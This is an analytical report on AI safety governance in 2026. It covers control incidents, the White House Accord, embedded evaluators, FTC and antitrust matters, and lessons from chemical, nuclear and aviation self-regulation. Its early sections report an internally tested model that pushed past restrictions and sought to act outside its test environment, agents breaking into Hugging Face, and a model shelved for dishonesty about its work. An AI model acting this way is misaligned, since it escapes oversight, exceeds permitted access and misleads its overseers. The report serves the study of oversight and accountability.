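The test created the danger in this case. A model is most dangerous when a company is testing how much harm it can do, with its safeguards reduced and a hard target to attack. OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That may be true, and it should reassure customers somewhat, but those safeguards were not fully in place during the test.

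Internal use carries a similar risk and can also reveal faults that formal tests miss. OpenAI has described a model that it tried out internally before release. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its test environment. It did so during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a harmless task in which it also found a real improvement. Its persistence made it both more useful and harder to contain. OpenAI learned this by letting the model work for long periods, which a brief test before launch may not allow.

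Since the July attack OpenAI has divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. It relies on isolation and monitoring most heavily during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. In September it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called the safety case an aspiration and conceded that such rigorous analysis is hard for AI because new abilities appear as models grow.

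A review at each stage would address much of what went wrong in July, but it would also produce many more decisions that outsiders never hear about. Customers and reporters can ask why a model's launch is late, but not why a company went ahead with a training run they did not know about.

### The federal practices of 16 October

The US government responded to the summer's incidents on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies grouped them into five stages: preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting.

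The agencies also introduced the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the agent or ability to oversee it. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary security incident. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. They also defined near-misses, which would presumably include some of the warnings that OpenAI overlooked in May and June.

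Much of the advice reads like lessons from Hugging Face. Developers should give agents only the access they need, assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls around them, and have independent auditors assess those controls. After an incident, they should check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.

The company's own leaders then decide whether to resume, much as OpenAI had done two weeks earlier. The practices would not have required OpenAI to get agreement from METR or CAISI. An executive who resumed too early would break no rule, unless some other law applied.

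Reporting is voluntary too, apart from existing legal duties such as reporting some cyber incidents to CISA. The agencies ask companies to give the government details of control incidents and near-misses, and to tell the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. The TechRadar article objects that the guidance is written for the laboratories and offers little to the organisations their agents attack. The complaint is fair, though its author sells security services to such organisations. Better controls at OpenAI would have protected Services Australia, but the guidance would not have required OpenAI to tell it any sooner.

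Congress is considering a firmer rule. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Such a deadline would help only if companies also got much better at detecting what their agents do, since the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

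## The White House Accord and the companies' record on voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". All the companies except xAI made voluntary safety promises to the Biden White House in 2023, so there is some evidence of how well they keep such promises.

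### The four layers

Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". In the first layer, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", a commitment that covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether these controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

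The accord names no public body to run any of this, so most of the practical choices fall to the company:

| Layer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Management | The company | Internal team and board committee | The company promises to resolve it |
| Internal team | Management | The company | Board committee | The team ensures a repair |
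| External auditor | The company | Presumably the company | Board committee | The committee ensures a repair |
| Board committee | The company | The company | Nobody outside has a right to see them | No penalty |

The accord sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors and does not require anyone to publish an audit, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that the accord also prescribes no particular testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

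Suppose an auditor discovers, a week before a launch, that a company's monitoring system misses a third of its agents' unauthorised actions. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which has promised to ensure that the company repairs the system. But the accord sets no deadline for the repair and no condition for releasing a model, so the company could launch on time, fix the monitoring later and still say it had kept its word.

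Some signatories already had stronger arrangements than the accord calls for. For example, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can overrule a release decision. The accord may matter more at a company that had no such committee or had never let an outsider examine its controls.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

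"Will aim to" is a weaker promise than the others, and a company whose committee met in March would arguably not have broken it. The order of the dates is also awkward, and none of them is for finishing an audit. An auditor hired on the last day of December might start work before the company has settled the standards to audit it against, and would have only a month before the board's review. The first review may therefore rest mostly on what the company's own staff report.

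Still, the deadlines are an improvement on the accord itself. Outsiders would struggle to show that a company's controls were not "robust", but they could more easily establish whether it had an auditor on 31 December.

### What the companies promised in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised internal and external security testing before release, "carried out in part by independent experts" (White House, 2023). They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and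 use AI on problems such as climate change.

The 2023 commitments covered more subjects than the 2026 accord and were tied more closely to release. They also included a promise to report publicly, which the accord lacks. The accord is more specific about who inside a company must check the controls and who must hear about problems. It also covers training as well as deployment, which is an improvement because the summer's worst incident involved a model that OpenAI had built for internal use.

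The accord calls for an external auditor "or evaluator" to carry out assessments, and a firm that visited for two weeks a year could satisfy that provision. It does not commit the companies to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle, although Sanger (2026) cited such a commitment as an advance on the earlier agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised embedded evaluators two weeks before the accord.

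The earlier promises depended somewhat on who was president. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would stand by their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Customers could not tell which companies still considered themselves bound, though declining to comment did not mean a company had abandoned its promises.

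### How far they kept those promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

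The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, in last place, 13.3%. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in the second.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. If the paper's other scores are right, the lower figure is correct, because the five remaining companies did not earn enough points for the higher one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The best average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

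These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing publicly about it, perhaps for good security reasons, scored zero. Wang and colleagues concede this, but argue that most companies could reveal more without harming themselves. Some of the scores were also generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

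A high score also does not mean that the promise caused the behaviour. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly if the White House had never asked, and none of the 30 indicators records whether a company delayed or changed a release. In 2026, agents from the company with the best score in 2025 broke into Hugging Face. The break-in does not make the study wrong, because the indicators did not cover the containment of agents during tests, but it is a good reason not to treat a record of kept promises as a measure of safety.

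Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, tailored to each kind of company, and publicly verifiable, for example through a report after six months. The December deadlines make the accord's commitments somewhat more specific, but the accord does little to help the public verify them.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A newer study looked at the companies' safety frameworks, which sixteen companies had promised to write at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

 

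*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall without new research.

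The researchers gave low marks for wording that lets a company decide later what it meant. Many frameworks state that the company "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, without specifying who makes the final decision. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the role of internal audit, which the accord's second layer now calls for.

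Stelling and colleagues rated what the documents promise, so the study cannot show whether the companies complied. The study also predates Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause. But compliance with a framework this vague is hard to judge, because almost any decision can be made to fit it.

The nearest thing to an outside check on compliance comes from METR, the research organisation that examined the Hugging Face incident. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that the company's models could automate research and development. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and too poorly framed questions to reveal much about the overall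 risk.

The criticism had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but it did not visibly affect any release. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by the time it appeared, Anthropic was already supplying the much stronger Mythos Preview to its partners.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with much of an employee's access. On 12 September Amodei promised in an essay that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model's training, which a brief test before release does not cover.

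The earlier terms were restrictive. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the evaluation before publication. METR (2026) disclosed these terms at the top of the post.

Anthropic has since gone further, and by 15 October had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

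Those terms apply only to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions.

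OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of assessments. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers and whether anyone would notice if they did. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

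In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators get what each evaluation needs, which gives OpenAI more say over where they look than employee-level access would. Apollo, one of the evaluators, cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

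That restriction would matter less if employees felt free to talk. In the autumn OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from conversations with staff.

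An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is less clearly independent of Anthropic, which pays it for its work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

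Some embedded evaluators are in place, most clearly METR's at Anthropic, and they know more than outside testers did in the spring. They can advise the company, but none of the reported terms lets an evaluator delay a release, and the company can choose a different evaluator next time. They can also publish. METR released reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November (METR lists both). A company that ignored a public warning from its embedded evaluators would have much to explain if something then went wrong.

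### Whether anyone can enforce a promise

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force when a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models when it has no such auditor, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this FTC power as the accord's means of enforcement.

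FTC enforcement would work better for some promises than others. The FTC could easily prove that a company had hired no auditor, but it would have much more trouble proving that the company's controls were not "robust" or that a board committee had been too lenient. It would probably also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of the accord. A company can also withdraw a promise openly before breaking it. Anthropic did so with its pledge to pause, and no regulator is known to have objected.

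The FTC is already investigating the industry, though not over the accord. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened the inquiry in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In mid-October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

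The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies claimed with what they did. But when it confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and no case against either company is known to have followed. The FTC was also expected to examine METR, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. There may be a good reason to examine METR, but small non-profits could become more reluctant to do this work if it leads to federal investigations of them.

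Ferguson is a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy and is meant to keep America in the lead. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", but he insists that he will enforce existing law strictly, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). State officials have similar powers and may be quicker to use them. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law the day before the subpoenas became public.

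The FTC can punish a company after it breaks a promise, and the case may make other companies more careful, but it will rarely come in time to change a particular launch.

Investors and the public can act faster. Shareholders can sue a publicly traded company that misled them about its controls, and Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its public offering to expect close attention from regulators. In a poll by AP and NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

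But shareholders also want growth. While the FTC was demanding testimony, Asianet Newsable described small investors' mood about Anthropic as "extremely bullish", and the company was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Investors will punish a company for an accident that loses customers. They are less likely to reward it for missing a quarter's sales to prevent an accident, because nobody sees the accident that was prevented. Companies' concern for their reputation seems more likely to lead them to make promises than to keep the expensive parts. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the day it appeared, but the agreements that followed two months later were narrower.

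### When rivals agree to slow down

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. The obvious answer is for the leading companies to slow down together, as Amodei proposed in his September essay. But US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers, much as it forbids them from fixing prices. If Anthropic alone delays a model for three months, its customers can switch to OpenAI, but an agreement between the two companies to delay would leave them with nowhere better to go.

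On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (as xAI is now known) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

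The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety. On this view, Anthropic could lawfully withhold Mythos Preview and OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, as long as neither had arranged it with the other.

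The suit may well fail. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, and no company is known to have delayed anything because of such an agreement. OpenAI's pause later that month followed a fault in its own systems. But even an unsuccessful suit can make lawyers nervous about the next meeting. The accord commits the signatories to meet regularly on safety standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warned that this could raise antitrust concerns too. A shared standard for monitoring agents would probably be much easier to defend in court than a shared timetable for launches.

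Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both could be right, since a company can admit evaluators or publish its test results without anyone's permission, but a joint pause may require an exemption. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and his administration is not known to have issued a waiver. His signature on the accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law.

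### The case for self-policing, and Buchanan's reply

The Cato Institute makes a serious case for the accord. It argues that developers understand their models better than any agency does, and that the technology changes faster than officials can write rules. Under the accord, a company has to show that its controls are sound, and a technically skilled auditor then examines that claim. The company can choose the best auditor available without waiting for the government to license one. An audit may reveal a flaw before it harms anyone. If harm occurs, the records should help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake.

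Events in 2026 lend this some support. OpenAI expects its staff to pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes if they cannot rule out a serious breach, and no regulator could respond that fast. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for being overeager and dishonest about its work, faults that a statute written a year earlier might easily not have covered. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

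The same freedom let OpenAI overlook the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in and release its first Critical model before its rules for such models were ready. Cato asks what would happen if a new laboratory declined to join the accord, and who would decide whether a company's controls were robust. It also worries that the accord places no limits on the government, which could respond to a broken promise with a lawsuit or another export-control order.

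Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, thinks the voluntary approach has already been tried. "We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough," he told Sanger, and he said that was why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked the order, leaving only the pledges. Buchanan argues that the government needs to act again because the models are now much more capable. He has consulted for Anthropic and other companies, so he is not a detached observer, but his account of what the drafters believed is first-hand. It weakens any claim that the 2023 commitments are a model of self-regulation for later governments.

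Buchanan and Cato disagree less about audits than about whether the law should require them. A law could require an independent audit, let the company choose its technical methods, and still keep most of the advantages that Cato describes. The company could no longer skip the audit, and a new laboratory could not avoid one by declining to sign the accord. In the accord, the signatories themselves concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and some states have begun to do so.

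## Self-policing in the chemical, nuclear and aircraft industries

Older industries have policed themselves long enough to provide some evidence of whether safety promises need to be backed by law. American chemical companies did so with almost no outside enforcement, while nuclear utilities did so under a powerful regulator. Boeing's own employees checked its aircraft on the government's behalf.

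### Responsible Care and the firms that joined

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

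The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the duty to reduce waste by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper. Every year it graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the first large statistical test of the programme.

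King and Lenox could test the programme because American plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

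The firms that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than similar firms. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, measured relative to their branch of the industry. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that relies on firms changing their membership, but few firms did so in those years. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that membership slowed it. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could accurately report large reductions even if it was improving more slowly than its competitors.

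King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A poor performer could join to benefit from the other members' reputation, and any member could sign the codes and skip the expensive work. Membership also made it harder for outsiders to tell careful firms from careless ones.

### Pollution, accidents and outside certification

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that firms might have joined because they were struggling with pollution and wanted help, in which case they would have improved slowly anyway. They tried to remove this bias by using facts about a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it should not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. (The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana.)

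Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reported a worse result for the programme, estimating in the published version that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by other firms. The difference equals nearly four years of progress, as pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the time. The exact figure is uncertain because they found no average effect in most of their tests in an earlier draft.

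The same two researchers found that the programme did prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. Another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that saved about $180 million a year. The programme may have worked better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, AI companies might be better at policing faults that damage their own systems or drive customers away than at policing harm to strangers.

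In 2002 the industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced third-party verification for a new security programme. From 2005 every member had to get its management system certified by an independent auditor.

Third-party certification is the closest precedent for the external auditors in the White House Accord, and its results were disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

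An early draft of the emissions study suggests two reasons. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, which a heavy polluter can also have. Companies may also have had less left to improve, because by 2002 the law required 75% of what the original programme had asked for, up from 13% in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious class of process accidents since 2017. These are the industry's own figures, and without figures for non-members, readers cannot tell how much of the fall is due to the programme.

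### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and told the utilities to "set and police" their own standards of excellence. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, they had begun doing so before the commission released its final report, by incorporating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

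INPO sends teams to inspect each plant against standards stricter than the legal minimum. In 1991 it inspected each plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. INPO has no legal authority over the utilities and relies partly on peer pressure among their chief executives, who don't want their plants to worry the others.

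The utilities also have a financial stake in each other's safety. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government nuclear inspectors, points out that the plants in effect insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A utility that disliked INPO's findings would therefore find it very hard to leave.

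The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up this self-policing with its power to license, inspect and fine the plants. Its resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety problem in them, but the inspectors could not keep the reports or use them as a basis for regulatory action. A plant's staff could therefore speak fairly freely to INPO, but the company could not use INPO's confidentiality to hide a serious fault from the government. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

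But the arrangement kept some safety information from the public. INPO does not publish its reports, and about 12 times in two years the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. In 1982 the NRC also cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work, so self-policing had begun to replace a little of the government's oversight even here. In 1991, however, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections.

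### How well INPO worked

In a detailed 1994 study of INPO, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. How much of the improvement INPO caused is hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every firm usually joins such a programme at once, which leaves no outsiders to compare with the members. Reliabilityweb credits the improvement to self-regulation, industry leadership, a stronger safety culture and better first-line supervisors.

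The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the nuclear regulator, the NRC, favoured the industry and had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. If that is right, INPO may deserve more of the credit for the industry's safety record, or the industry may have been less safe than it looked.

The evidence for INPO's success is therefore weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, but INPO's design makes its success plausible. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, the co-chairman of another presidential commission, suggested a similar body for offshore drilling. He said it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

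### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

A new airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer under a system called organization designation authorization, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Employees known as authorised representatives act for the FAA while remaining on the manufacturer's payroll.

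The system makes sense in principle, because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone at the agency could. But two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes for 18 months. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The investigators also named production pressure as a cause, according to Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*.

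They documented several cases in which authorised representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reported that in 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design adequately. Boeing also withheld information that cast doubt on whether pilots would react to a fault within four seconds, as assumed in federal guidelines. The rules did not require Boeing to share this information with the FAA or customers.

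A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary viewed delegation more favourably. It warned that radical changes could undermine the expertise behind a "remarkable level of safety" achieved over decades. Both conclusions may be right. Delegation had worked on many aircraft, but the FAA depended on manufacturers' employees to report problems, and employees are unreliable at this when their employer is in a hurry.

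Congress chose to reform the system rather than abolish it. The House committee took up a certification bill two weeks after releasing its report, according to *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020). In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and forbids supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with those people's work.

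### What separated success from failure

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | Nuclear utilities | Boeing before the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, insurance, NRC orders | FAA could refuse certification |
| Regulator able to step in | For breaches of law, not of the codes | Yes, with inspectors on site | Yes, but badly informed |
| Independent inspectors | Not required | Industry body separate from the plant | Boeing's own employees for delegated work |
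| Losses shared with rivals | Reputation | Reputation and accident costs | Mostly Boeing's own |

INPO had all four conditions, so nobody can say which mattered most. The other cases suggest that one or two are not enough. Responsible Care gained independent auditors in 2005 and showed no measurable improvement as a result. The FAA had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX but lacked the information that would have led it to use that power. King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders" should impose sanctions, but Boeing's representatives, though informed, were not outsiders.

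The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, adds that effective programmes give members a forum for changing the rules, and that outside pressure can come from campaign groups as well as government. Campaign groups may be able to put pressure on a company when customers can boycott its product, but it is harder to imagine them doing so over an unreleased AI model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

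When an accident at one firm hurts the others, they have a reason to act together, but not necessarily to make anything safer. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. Outsiders may have learned to tell good firms from bad ones, or the programme may simply have reassured them. A trade association can protect its members' shared reputation by changing public opinion, which usually costs less than making the plants safer.

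### How far AI companies resemble them

The small number of companies is the best argument for an AI version of INPO. Six signed the accord, and a group that small can watch its members closely. Some may also value the industry's reputation enough to contribute more than their share to protecting it. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring new rules for all of them.

But Anthropic does not have to pay for OpenAI's accidents, and might gain customers from them. Government regulation limited competition between the nuclear utilities, so a plant manager gave away little by telling another utility how to prevent a valve failure. An AI company that explains how it trains a model to stay within its limits may be giving away part of its product. Antitrust law is also an obstacle. King and Lenox cite it as one reason the chemical association had so little power to punish its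 members.

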